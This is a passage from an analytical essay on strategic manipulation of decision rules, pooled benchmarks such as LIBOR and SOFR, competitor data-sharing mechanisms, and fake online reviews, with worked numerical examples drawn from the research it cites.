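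Secrecy can also make a robust rule less accurate, because a raised bar only works if qualified people know they have to clear it. Suppose the lender's bar is 650 but applicants think it is equally likely to be 610 or 650. Someone with a true score of 605 can pay 0.10 to reach 610, for what they think is a half chance of acceptance, or 0.90 to reach 650 and be certain. The first looks like the better bet, so they choose it and are rejected. Someone at 620 already thinks they have a half chance and would have to pay 0.60 to make acceptance certain, so they stay put and are also rejected. The lender turns away every qualified applicant from 600 to 624. Announcing the bar would fix this without letting in anyone unqualified.

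*Strategic Classification in the Dark* defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error a robust classifier makes when people don't know the rule, and gives a condition under which this extra error is always positive. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies an option between secrecy and full disclosure, where designers reveal something true but incomplete, such as a list of rules that includes the real one. It finds that this can improve accuracy even though it makes gaming easier. For example, a lender might say that its cutoff is not 610 without explaining how it calculates the score.

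Publishing a decision rule will probably do damage if the operator didn't account for gaming when designing it. But if the operator designed the rule with people's adaptation in mind, hiding it may be a mistake.

### Rewarding changes that help

The example so far assumes that every point applicants add is fake. If raising their true scores cost slightly less than faking the increase, applicants between 550 and 599 would raise their true scores instead. A bar of 600 would then increase the number of qualified applicants, and the lender would have no reason to raise the bar to 650.

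Designers can encourage honest effort through the weights they choose. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to a student's exam mark and 2 to the homework mark, while an hour of copying adds 5 to homework and nothing to the exam. A student who wants the highest total will study if the exam has more weight than the homework, and copy if it has less. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, prove that if any reasonable rule can get people to put their effort where the designer wants it, a simple weighted sum can too. But no such rule would work if an hour of cheating added more to both marks than an hour of study, because cheating would then give the higher total whatever the weights.

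*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) makes a similar case for whole models. When people change a feature that causes the outcome, the outcome changes too, so the model stays accurate and the interests of the institution and the applicants are more closely aligned. But Miller, Milli and Hardt showed that identifying these features is as hard as causal discovery in general. Restricting a model to them can also make it less accurate, because many useful predictors don't cause the outcome.

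Dropping every feature that looks easy to fake is a cruder version of the same idea. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, this made rules harder to game but sometimes discarded so much information that the rules predicted worse overall. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, note that earlier work found no way to design a single classifier that prevents faking when faking is easier than real effort. They study a series of stages that rise in both difficulty and reward, as in a career. For most operators, it is probably simpler to make faking harder or real improvement easier.

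### Retraining on the responses

Many companies do none of this and simply retrain when a model gets worse. Whether that works depends on how people respond to each new version.

Suppose the lender from the earlier example starts with a bar of 600, scores are whole numbers and all equally common, and the lender later finds out who was qualified. Everyone from 550 to 599 fakes a score of 600. The lender sees that nearly all the people reporting exactly 600 are unqualified, and raises the bar to 601. Everyone from 551 to 600 then reports 601, so the lender raises it to 602, and so on up to 625. By then the people reporting 625 have true scores from 575 to 625. Slightly more than half of them are qualified, so the lender sees no reason in the data to reject them and stops raising the bar.

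After twenty-five rounds of retraining, half of the original mistakes remain. A bar of 650 would remove all of them, but the lender never reaches it because it treats the latest data as fixed in each round. Even if the lender started at 650, retraining could lower the bar. Nobody would report a score between 600 and 649, so any bar in that gap would fit the data perfectly. The retrained model might use 620, which would let in people whose true scores are as low as 570.

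Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of models that change the data they are meant to predict. They call a model stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back, and optimal if no other model would do better on the data that it would itself produce. In the example, 625 is stable and 650 is optimal. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model when

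sensitivity < curvature ÷ smoothness

Sensitivity is how far the data move when the model changes a little. Curvature is how sharply the training error rises around its minimum, so higher curvature determines the model more precisely. Smoothness is measured by the fastest rate at which the slope of the error can change, so a lower number is better. If sensitivity is half the right-hand side, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model, and ten rounds cut it about a thousandfold. If sensitivity is above the right-hand side, the process isn't guaranteed to settle. The lender's count of right and wrong decisions isn't smooth enough for the theorem to apply, so nothing guaranteed that the lender's process would settle.

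Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case where repeated retraining doesn't settle on a stable rule. They made the best predictor the easiest to fake. Ordinary training gave it a weight of 3.04, people faked it, and retraining cut the weight to 0.06. Few people then bothered to fake it, so it looked useful again, and the next round raised the weight to 3.11. The weight was still swinging after a thousand rounds. In the first four rounds, each model had a squared error below 4 on its own training data, but between about 600 and 4,300 once people had responded. The rule trained to expect faking had an error of about 2. Pooling the data from all earlier rounds reduced the swings but still produced a worse rule than training to expect faking.

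Those numbers come from a deliberately difficult setup. With costs measured in Nairobi, simulated retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse, slightly for income and more seriously for intelligence. Anyone who retrains should therefore judge each model by how it performs after people have adapted to it, because performance on the training data means very little here.

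Searching directly for the best rule has limits too. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable in the worst case in strategic classification.

All of this assumes that the lender learns who was qualified. Often it can't, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. One shortcut is to label the new model's training data with the old model's decisions. Suppose the old model approves anyone with a reported score of at least 600, and people with true scores of 550 or more have faked the scores they needed. If the lender trains on reported scores, the new model also learns a cutoff of 600. Checked against those labels, it looks perfect because it agrees with every decision the old model made, including the mistakes.

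The problem is worse if the lender trains on older records, from before people started faking. In those records, the model accepted everyone with a true score of 550 or more, so the new bar is 550. People with true scores of 500 or more then fake their way in, so the next bar is 500. The bar keeps falling by 50 points per generation, and the acceptance rate rises. To prevent this, the lender needs some labels that don't come from the model. It could get them by lending to a small random sample of rejected applicants and recording who repays.

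### When people respond differently

The bar of 650 is only right if k, the cost of faking one point, is 0.02. If k is 0.01, people can move 100 points and everyone from 550 up gets a loan. If k is 0.04, they can move only 25, and the lender rejects qualified people from 600 to 624. Some people also find gaming easier than others do. In Nairobi, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

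A decision rule may change what it costs people to adapt to it. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a school whose admissions decisions this year affect future applicants' costs in ways the school can't fully predict. A test that matters for long enough will attract tutors who make it easier to pass. An operator should expect to measure these costs more than once.

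Some people don't respond to the rule at all. Suppose 500 applicants have true scores just below 600, close enough to fake their way over it, and another 500 are between 600 and 650. If only 20 percent of people fake, a bar of 650 rejects 400 qualified applicants who reported honestly, while a bar of 600 lets in 100 unqualified ones. If 80 percent fake, the numbers are reversed. With scores spread evenly, the lender should keep the bar at 600 until about half of applicants are faking, then raise it to 650. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) makes the general point that the standard theory's stable solutions depend on everyone being perfectly strategic, and that its best rules can greatly harm people who aren't. I think this is the most serious objection to using the theory as it stands, and a reason to find out how many people fake before raising the bar.

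AI advice may lead more people to respond to a decision rule roughly as theory predicts. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each person should divide their effort between features, without showing the models the decision rule. On average, the advice raised scores and real qualifications about as much as the theoretical best response did, and GPT-5's advice did better than that response in two settings. Keeping a rule secret may therefore protect it less than it used to, now that anyone can ask an AI model for a decent guess at how to respond to it.

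For individuals, the models matched the theory less closely. They spread effort more evenly across features than the theory predicts, and varied it more from person to person. This variation makes it less of a worry that everyone who asks the same chatbot will make the same change, which would violate the usual assumption that people respond independently. The assumption still fails when places are limited and one applicant's gain is another's loss. Xie and colleagues also used simulated people who followed the advice exactly, which real applicants may not do.

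Newer models can also be vulnerable to people who adapt to a decision rule. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN learn from a huge variety of artificial tables and can then make predictions from a new table without further training, which makes them attractive for credit scoring. In *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out that those artificial tables don't include people changing their data to get a loan. When they increased the share of manipulated entries, TabPFN's accuracy fell and it wrongly accepted more people. They also prove that if some real tasks differ enough from anything in the pretraining, part of the error remains however many examples the model is given.

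Their remedy is to add simulated examples of manipulated entries to the table the model reads before it predicts. This improved accuracy without retraining, and it takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning when people change tactics often. But the manipulation in their tests came from an assumed formula for what people gain by faking and how much effort or money it takes, as in the Apontador experiment. A lender using the method would still have to find out how much effort or money its own applicants need to fake their entries.

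## Pooling data from competing firms

Unlike a loan applicant, who cares about one decision, a firm that pools data with its competitors also has to consider how they will use its contribution. The pool may produce a single published figure, a shared dataset or a model that all the firms use. The best documented example is LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates. LIBOR involved no AI, but like many pooled datasets, it had contributors with a stake in the result, a known rule for combining their reports, and little checking.

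### How banks shaped LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Each day, every bank on a panel reported the rate at which it thought it could borrow just before 11:00 a.m., without having to point to an actual loan. Until February 2011, 16 banks reported for US dollars. The data company Thomson Reuters dropped the four highest and four lowest reports and averaged the other eight. Anyone with access to its data service could see the average and each bank's report. The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), in which the UK regulator fined Barclays £59.5 million, describes this procedure.

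People used LIBOR to set what they owed each other on loans, mortgages and derivatives (contracts whose payments depend on some other figure). *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015) gives two reasons for banks to misreport their borrowing costs. A bank that reported paying more to borrow looked weaker, which was dangerous during the financial crisis. A bank could also profit from its derivatives if LIBOR moved slightly in its favor.

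Even a tiny change in LIBOR could be worth a lot of money. In March 2006 a Barclays trader asked the bank's submitter, the employee who filed its reports, for a low three-month rate the following Monday, when about $80 billion of the desk's contracts depended on it. That Monday the submitter wrote, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90 percent instead of 4.91. If Barclays was among the middle eight banks, this lowered LIBOR by an eighth of 0.01 percentage points. That would be worth about $250,000 on $80 billion over three months, assuming all the contracts gained from a lower rate.

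The regulator found at least 173 requests from traders about Barclays' dollar LIBOR reports between January 2005 and May 2009. It compared 111 of them with what Barclays then reported. About 70 percent of the reports fitted the request, 14 percent did not, and the rest were unclear. Some matches could be coincidences, but submitters often agreed to the requests in writing, and one set a calendar reminder to put the rate down. Traders also lobbied their counterparts at other banks, mostly about EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for euros. Barclays had no specific controls on its reports until December 2009.

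### Why dropping the extremes was not enough

A firm can shift the average of pooled reports even if the operator drops the highest and lowest ones, because a false report changes which of the others are dropped. Suppose eight firms report 3.00, 3.01 and so on up to 3.07, and the operator drops the two highest and the two lowest. The remaining four average 3.035. If the firm at 3.02 reports 3.20 instead, the operator drops that report but now keeps 3.06, which is no longer one of the two highest. The middle four are then 3.03 to 3.06, and their average is 3.045. If the firm at 3.03 also reports 3.20, the operator drops both false reports, but the average rises to 3.055.

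| Firms falsely reporting 3.20 | Plain average | Average of the middle four | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.035 | 3.035 | 3.035 |
| The firm at 3.02 | 3.058 | 3.045 | 3.045 |
| Also the firm at 3.03 | 3.079 | 3.055 | 3.055 |
| Also the firm at 3.04 | 3.099 | 3.095 | 3.065 |

Trimming limits the damage from extreme reports, since a report of 30 would move the result no further than one of 3.20. But a contributor can still gain by moving its report from the low side to the high side. With a third false report, the operator can no longer drop them all, and one enters the average. False reports like these distort the median less than they distort the trimmed average.

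Some Barclays traders asked for a report extreme enough to get the bank "kicked out" of the average, because that could move LIBOR in the direction they wanted.

Trimming doesn't help when most contributors shade their reports in the same direction, as with the thousand people who each added 0.1. From September 2007, Barclays sometimes lowered the rates it reported to avoid bad press. Its rates were still high compared with other banks', and Barclays believed the others were reporting rates that were too low. Duffie and Stein cite research showing that LIBOR was well below what banks were really paying, so trimming may have removed some of the more accurate reports. Publishing each bank's report added to the pressure, because journalists could see which banks claimed to be paying the most. The operator of a similar pool could delay publishing individual reports until they are no longer news.

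Regulators worldwide fined a dozen banks and brokerages almost $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hayes Libor Win Puts Fraud Convictions in Scandal at Risk* (2025). It was harder to prove that individuals had been dishonest. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two traders, Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo, because the trial judges had misdirected the juries. As Jenner & Block's *UK Supreme Court Decision in R v Hayes/Palombo* explains, the court held that a report influenced by trading advantage is not automatically dishonest, and that a bank could choose from a range of rates instead of reporting the cheapest.

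If an operator asks contributors for a judgement and several answers are defensible, a contributor can pick the profitable one, and the operator will struggle to justify a penalty. It is safer to ask for something the operator can check.

### Counting transactions

LIBOR had fallen out of use by 2024. Its successor for US dollars is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which is based on actual overnight loans backed by US government debt. The New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data* defines it as a volume-weighted median. The Fed sorts the loans by interest rate and takes the rate at which the running total reaches half the money lent. Since November 2024 it has excluded some loans between affiliated institutions, according to Mondaq's *Updates to the SOFR calculation methodology in the DVP segment*. Firms with the same owner may have little reason to charge each other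 a market rate.

Basing a rate on transactions makes it more expensive to fake, because a false price loses somebody money. But there have to be enough transactions. Banks made few of the three-month and six-month loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure, and Duffie and Stein argue that such a thin market could not safely support hundreds of trillions of dollars in derivatives. Including other kinds of borrowing would make the rate harder to manipulate, though it would then measure something slightly different. Where transactions are scarce, an operator could also ask for quotes that contributors must honour if somebody accepts them.

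People can still manipulate a price by making real trades at false prices. Duffie and Dworczak (2021), in *Robust benchmark design*, work out how much each trade should count towards a financial benchmark, which is a published reference price. The benchmark's administrator commits to weights that depend on trade size, and traders then respond, so this is another Stackelberg game. The administrator chooses the weights to minimize the benchmark's average squared error, given how traders will respond.

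A simplified oil market shows why it matters whether a benchmark weights trades by size. Suppose 100 trades totalling 2 million barrels determine the benchmark, and a trader holds contracts that pay $1 million for every $1 the benchmark rises. The trader buys 1,000 barrels at $2 above their true value and loses $2,000. If every trade counts equally, the benchmark rises by 2 cents and the contracts pay $20,000. If trades count in proportion to their size, this one has a weight of 0.05 percent, so the benchmark rises by a tenth of a cent, the contracts pay $1,000, and the trader loses $1,000 overall.

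More generally, suppose the contracts pay R for each $1 rise in the benchmark, and a trade of s barrels has weight w(s). Overpaying by d dollars a barrel costs s × d and earns R × w(s) × d, so it is profitable when

R × w(s) > s

With equal weights, anyone who stands to gain can find a trade small enough to satisfy this condition. Duffie and Dworczak therefore give very small trades almost no weight. If the weights are proportional to size and the whole market trades V barrels, then w(s) = s/V and the condition becomes R > V. Manipulation pays only for someone whose contracts cover more oil than the whole market trades. With LIBOR, the derivatives were far larger than the underlying loans, so this condition would have been easy to meet.

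A trader with such large contracts would want to make the biggest distorting trade possible. Duffie and Dworczak's weights therefore level off for large trades, which limits the damage. But a trader can then cheat by splitting one large trade into several medium ones, which together count for more. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Robust Benchmark Design*, shows that if the administrator can't detect or deter this splitting, weights proportional to size are the best choice among unbiased weighted averages.

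The theory also implies that removing all manipulation is usually impossible, and would be a mistake even where it is possible. In the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014), Duffie and Dworczak explain that weights chosen to remove every incentive to cheat make poor use of the honest trades, so the benchmark is less accurate than one that allows a little manipulation. Their results cover only weighted averages, so they don't show whether a median like SOFR's would do better.

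### Why competitors withhold, invent or distort data

Firms that pool data to train a model rarely have a market price to check it against, and they have more ways to misbehave. The simplest is to contribute nothing. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) gives the example of taxi firms that could schedule drivers better if they shared their trip data, but each would also be helping its competitors.

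In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, two firms are more willing to share data when their products differ and when the learning task is hard. Suppose passengers would pay at most 1 per kilometre. A large firm's costs are 0.40 per kilometre and a smaller rival's are 0.50, and sharing data would bring both down to 0.38. Under the model's formula for firms that choose how much service to offer, sharing raises the large firm's profit by about 7 percent if the two services don't compete. If the services are close substitutes (0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical), its profit falls by 17 percent because sharing lowers the rival's costs more.

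An operator might respond by giving the pooled data only to firms that contribute a lot. But Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy point out in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (2023) that a firm can submit a large invented dataset, collect everyone else's real data and then discard the fake data it submitted. To get past a simple check, the firm can gather a few real records, fit a model to them and use it to generate the rest.

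Firms can also distort a shared model without handing over any data. In distributed training, each firm computes gradients, which indicate how to change the model to fit that firm's data better, and uses them to update a copy of the model that it exchanges with others. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that a firm benefits from exaggerating its gradients. If ten firms are estimating an overall average and one multiplies its gradients by 11, it counts as 11 firms out of 20 instead of one out of ten. The shared estimate ends up half as far from that firm's own average as it would have been otherwise. A firm might also add noise to its gradients to make its competitors' models worse.

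### Checking data before returning any

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy designed a mechanism in which the quality of the data a firm gets back depends on how well its submission matches the other firms' submissions. The firms all want to estimate the same average, such as what customers in a market typically spend. Each firm wants to minimize its squared error plus its data collection costs.

Suppose individual records have a variance of 100, and each costs 0.01 to collect, in the same units as the squared error. A firm on its own would collect 100 records. Its expected squared error would be 100/100 = 1 and its costs 1, for a total of 2. If 25 firms pooled their data, the ideal would be 20 records each. Each firm's error would be 100/500 = 0.2 and its costs 0.2, for a total of 0.4. But once the other 24 firms have contributed 480 records, the last firm could cut its total to about 0.21 by collecting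 nothing. If enough firms reason this way, the pool shrinks.

With five or more firms, the mechanism deals with this as follows:

1. Each firm collects records and submits a dataset, which it may have altered.
2. For each firm, the mechanism combines everyone else's submissions and draws a random subset, here 100 of the 480 records.
3. It takes the difference between the average of the firm's submission and the average of the subset, squares it, and multiplies it by a constant fixed in advance. This gives the firm's noise level.
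4. It returns the 100 records unchanged. It adds random noise with that variance to each of the other 380 before returning them, and tells the firm the noise level.
5. The firm estimates the average from its own records, the clean records and the noisy ones, with suitable weights.

The constant is set so that honest collection is worthwhile, but this example uses 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. A firm whose average is 2 away from the others' gets noise with a variance of 4, and its 380 noisy records are worth about as much as 365 clean ones. A firm that invents its data and ends up 10 away gets noise with a variance of 100, so its 380 records are worth only about 190 clean ones.

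Padding a small dataset with generated records doesn't make its average more accurate. The average of 20 real records is typically about 2.2 away from the truth, while the average of 5 is about 4.5 away. A firm that collects 5 records and generates 15 more from them still has an average based on 5, so it should expect more noise than if it had collected 20.

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy prove that, without using payments, the mechanism makes collecting enough data and submitting it honestly each firm's best response when all the others do the same (a Nash equilibrium). Every firm does better than it would alone, and the firms' combined errors and costs are at most twice the lowest possible total. The proof assumes that all firms sample the same population, pay the same known cost per record and have no prior idea of the answer. They didn't test the mechanism on real firms.

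Two of its assumptions would worry me most if the contributors were rivals. It assumes that firms care only about their own accuracy, but a firm that profits from competitors' mistakes might accept noisier data in return for misleading them. The fake data it submits would contaminate what honest firms receive and make their own submissions look wrong. It also assumes that the other firms are honest. If most banks on a panel are reporting falsely low rates, comparing each bank with the rest penalizes any bank that reports truthfully.

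### Other ways to make honesty pay

Peer prediction also compares contributors with each other, but it uses the comparison to set payments. Suppose two firms label the same product photos as faulty or fine. Half the products are faulty, and each firm is independently right 80 percent of the time. One simple rule takes the rate at which the firms' labels match on the same photo and subtracts the rate at which one firm's label for a photo matches the other's label for a different photo. Each firm is paid $1 per photo times the difference. If both firms label honestly, the rates are 68 percent and 50 percent, so each earns 18 cents per photo. If both always say "fine", both rates are 100 percent and they earn nothing.

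But if half the photos are dark and both firms label only the dark ones faulty, they agree on every shared photo and half the mismatched ones, and earn 50 cents. Peer prediction rewards agreement, so it works badly when contributors can agree on something easier than the truth. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) adds that peer prediction doesn't measure how much each contribution improves the model.

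They propose an auction that does take this into account. The buyer gives each dataset a quality score, multiplies it by the estimated improvement in the model, and divides the provider's asking price by the result. It then accepts the best-value datasets that fit its budget. Each chosen provider receives the highest price it could have asked and still been chosen. Overstating costs therefore can't raise a provider's payment, but it can lose the sale.

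Payments under this rule can exceed the buyer's budget, because the selection step as described limits only the asking prices. Suppose the buyer has $70,000, provider A asks $40,000 for data worth 4 units, and provider B asks $30,000 for data worth 2. Both fit the budget at their asking prices. But A could have asked for almost $60,000 before falling behind B, so A receives $60,000 and B receives $30,000, for a total of $90,000. The formal guarantee of honesty also covers only costs. Protection against fake or padded data depends on the quality score, which providers may also learn to game.

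Chen and Wang's payment rule is for firms that train a model together without a central server. After each round, every pair of neighbours compares how abruptly each firm's model has changed, using

(newest value − 2 × previous value + value before that)²

If the model is a single number, a firm whose number goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.4 scores 0, and one whose number goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.9 scores 0.25. The firm with the higher score pays the other in proportion to the difference, so at $100 per point it would pay $25. Steady learning keeps a firm's score low, while exaggerated or noisy gradients cause jumps that raise it. Both firms have already seen the numbers, so neither can misstate the payment.

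The rule does not address sabotage. Chen and Wang acknowledge that a malicious participant could even collect payments by always using very small gradients. Their formula for a firm's reward also counts only the quality of that firm's model, so it leaves out what the firm might earn by making a competitor's model worse.

*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) assumes that customers tend to choose the firm with the better model, and proposes contracts that leave the firms' relative market shares unchanged. The firm with the most data receives everything in the pool, and each of the others receives just enough to improve its model by the same percentage.

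Suppose a firm with n records sells to a fraction n/(n + 1,000) of the customers who visit it. Two firms with 5,000 records each would share everything, raising their success rates from 83.3 to 90.9 percent, a 9 percent improvement. If one firm has 9,000 records and the other has 1,000, the larger firm improves by only 1 percent, from 90 to 90.9 percent, even with all the smaller firm's data. The smaller firm is therefore also limited to a 1 percent improvement, from 50 to 50.5 percent, which takes only 20 extra records.

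In simulations with hotel bookings from Expedia, the contract raised profits by 8 to 68 percent, with larger gains when firms held similar amounts of data. A single firm that hid some of its data gained at most 0.038 percent, and when two firms did so, each gained at most 1.42 percent. The proof that hiding data never benefits a firm assumes that each extra record helps less than the one before, which wasn't always true of the Expedia data.

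Colin-Mourre and colleagues argue that firms can't overstate how much data they have because they must hand it over, but a firm could hand over invented records. In the example above, if the smaller firm added 4,000 fake records to its 1,000 real ones, the formula would give it about 1,360 of the larger firm's records instead of 20. An operator would need to check that the data are real before using such a contract.

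Sometimes the operator can't check a dataset or compare it with anyone else's. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* examines when an unverifiable report is still useful, if the sender faces no penalty for misreporting and the learner knows which way the sender is biased. Suppose the best setting for a model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the learner to choose a setting 0.1 higher than the best one. The learner can't trust an exact figure, but it can learn something from a report of "low" or "high". If the sender says "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it, the learner's best guesses are 0.15 and 0.65. If the best setting is exactly 0.3, the sender wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two guesses, so it has no reason to switch reports.

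For a bias of b, the cut-off is 0.5 − 2b, which reaches zero when b is 0.25. At that bias or above, every sender would rather say "high", so the learner gets no information from the report. An operator who must rely on unverifiable reports may therefore do better to ask for broad bands than for precise figures.

None of this work put real firms' money at stake, so the evidence for all five approaches is weaker than the evidence from the Nairobi experiment on decision rules.

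| Approach | Main assumptions | What the theory promises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | Honest reports are related, and contributors don't coordinate on something else | Honesty is a best response if others are honest | Theory, in the versions Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues review |
| Payment for marginal value | The buyer can audit quality and estimate each dataset's benefit | Misstating costs never pays, whatever others do | Theory |
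| Payments during distributed training | Firms are selfish but not malicious; convex losses, which have no misleading low points | If others are honest, the total gain from lying stays limited however long training lasts, and the model still converges | Simulated firms on image and text data |
| Equal-gain contracts | Firms' records are genuine and similar, with diminishing returns to more data | Hiding data never pays, whatever others declare | Simulated firms on Expedia data |
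| Unverifiable reports | One sender, whose bias the learner knows | Identifies when a report can carry information | Theory |

### Whether rivals may pool data at all

Competition law may prohibit a pool even if its contributors are honest. Competitors who see each other's prices or plans can more easily keep prices high, and authorities increasingly treat exchanging information as an offence in itself. BIAC's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note from a business lobby that wants clearer permission to share, reports that the US Department of Justice withdrew its "safe harbor" guidance in 2023. That year the department also sued Agri Stats, which compiled benchmarking reports for meat processors. A settlement proposed in May 2026 called for the company to change its practices.

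According to BIAC, firms can have good reasons to share some kinds of data, such as data on fraud, credit risk and insurance claims. The legal risk depends partly on how old and how aggregated the data is. Aggregation makes collusion harder but can also hide a false report. An independent operator can reduce this trade-off by checking each firm's records individually, keeping them confidential, and releasing only older or combined results to the competitors.

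## Keeping reviews and ratings usable

A seller on a review platform can pay strangers to post reviews, whereas a firm in a data pool submits its own records. Thirty-five reviews from thirty-five real accounts may therefore reflect one seller's wishes. Reviews are also used more widely than most pooled data, because shoppers, search rankings, AI summaries and recommendation models all draw on the same ones.

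### Inside the market

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) draws on data from private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants joined these groups and recorded about 1,500 products. Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". In 2020, about 23 were active on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members each, although many people probably belonged to more than one.

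Sellers posted a photo and some search words instead of a link, to avoid detection by Amazon. The reviewer found the product, paid full price, waited about ten days and posted a five-star review, after which the seller refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15 percent of products, the seller added a commission averaging $6.24. Sellers wanted US accounts with a history of reviews, and encouraged long reviews with photos.

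Most of these products had been on sale for months and were well rated. The medians were five months on sale, 45 reviews and 4.5 stars. Almost none of the products came from well-known brands. He and colleagues found US trademark records for about 70 percent of the products, and 84 percent of those belonged to sellers in China.

In the first two weeks of a campaign, the average rating in new reviews rose by about 0.11 stars, and the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, including purchases by the paid reviewers. But many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reviews.

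Amazon inadvertently created a better test in March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around then and gained almost no reviews as a result. He and colleagues compared these products with others whose sellers had recruited at different times, matching them on age, ratings and number of reviews. The sales rank of the 74 products worsened by about 22 percent, while that of the others improved by about 16 percent. This is good evidence that fake reviews raise sales, though the comparison group is small.

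The benefit faded when sellers stopped buying fake reviews. Sales fell, one-star reviews became more common, and average ratings in new reviews ended up below their level at the start of the campaign. Products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days did worst. Two months after their campaigns ended, more than 20 percent of their new ratings were one star. These results are evidence against some economists' suggestion that good new products might use fake reviews to get noticed, much as they use advertising.

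### What a better rating costs

Suppose a product has 40 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, on a site that displays a plain average. To raise an average r over N reviews to a target t, a seller needs

N × (t − r) ÷ (5 − t)

five-star reviews. Reaching 4.2 takes 40 × 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 35 of them, and reaching 4.5 takes 80. With 400 reviews instead of 40, reaching 4.2 would take 350. A long record of honest reviews is therefore a defence in itself.

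Amazon treats the purchase as an ordinary sale, so the seller recovers most of the refunded price but still pays for making the product, sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission. By He and colleagues' figures, a fake review of a $25 product that costs $15 to make costs the seller about $19. Each genuine sale earns $8 after production costs and an 8 percent commission, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, a review costs about $24, a sale earns $3, and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales.

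The first seller would pay about $680 for 35 reviews and recover the money after 85 extra sales, while the second would pay about $850 and need 284 extra sales to break even. Buying reviews is therefore most attractive to sellers whose products cost little to make relative to their price, and those products are often low quality.

Deleting only some of the reviews leaves much of the benefit in place. If the site later removes 15 of the 35 reviews, the rating falls only from 4.2 to 4.0. Amazon eventually deleted an average of 43 percent of the reviews on the products He and colleagues tracked. Half of those deletions took more than 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days.

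### Why a platform may gain little from removing fakes

Fake reviews mislead shoppers about particular products, and they also make shoppers doubt reviews in general. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, separate the two effects. In their simplest model, a shopper who sees a rating R estimates a product's quality as

P(fake) × quality if fake + (1 − P(fake)) × R

where P(fake) is the shopper's estimate of the chance that the seller bought reviews. Suppose a rating suggests a quality of 0.9, and the shopper thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is inflated and that the true quality would then be 0.5. The estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. An honest product with the same rating gets the same 0.74, so its seller pays for other sellers' cheating.

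Gandhi and colleagues define quality as the chance that a genuine buyer leaves a positive review. They estimate that it averages 0.41 for products whose sellers bought reviews and 0.64 for products whose sellers did not. If half of the reviews for a typical product in the first group are fake, about 70 percent of its reviews will be positive (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41), and it will look better than a typical product in the second group.

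UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* describes a survey in which shoppers guessed reasonably well how common fake reviews were, but were bad at identifying which products had them. Reading the reviews didn't help. Shoppers were too suspicious of five-star ratings and paid little attention to the number of reviews, which was a much better guide.

The researchers then simulated the market with and without fake reviews, and with and without suspicion, letting sellers adjust their prices. The changes below are calculated from the totals in the 2024 draft, relative to a market with neither fake reviews nor suspicion.

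| Fake reviews present? | Shoppers suspicious? | Consumer welfare | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.8% | +0.7% |
| No | Yes | +0.2% | −1.7% |
| Yes | Yes | −0.7% | −1.0% |

Suspicion of reviews on its own slightly helps shoppers, because sellers who can't stand out through ratings have to compete on price. Fake reviews harm shoppers mostly by leading them to buy worse products. The average loss is small, and the draft gives it as 15 cents in one place and 24 cents in another. Sellers are affected more. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in the 2025 version, buying reviews raised unit sales by 27.2 percent and honest sellers lost 4.4 percent.

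The last two rows show the platform's problem. If Amazon quietly deleted every fake review but shoppers stayed suspicious, its revenue would fall by a further 0.8 percent. If it deleted them and shoppers believed it had, revenue would rise by about 1 percent. Most of the commercial benefit comes from convincing shoppers, so a platform could be tempted to advertise strict enforcement and delete only enough fake reviews to make the claim credible.

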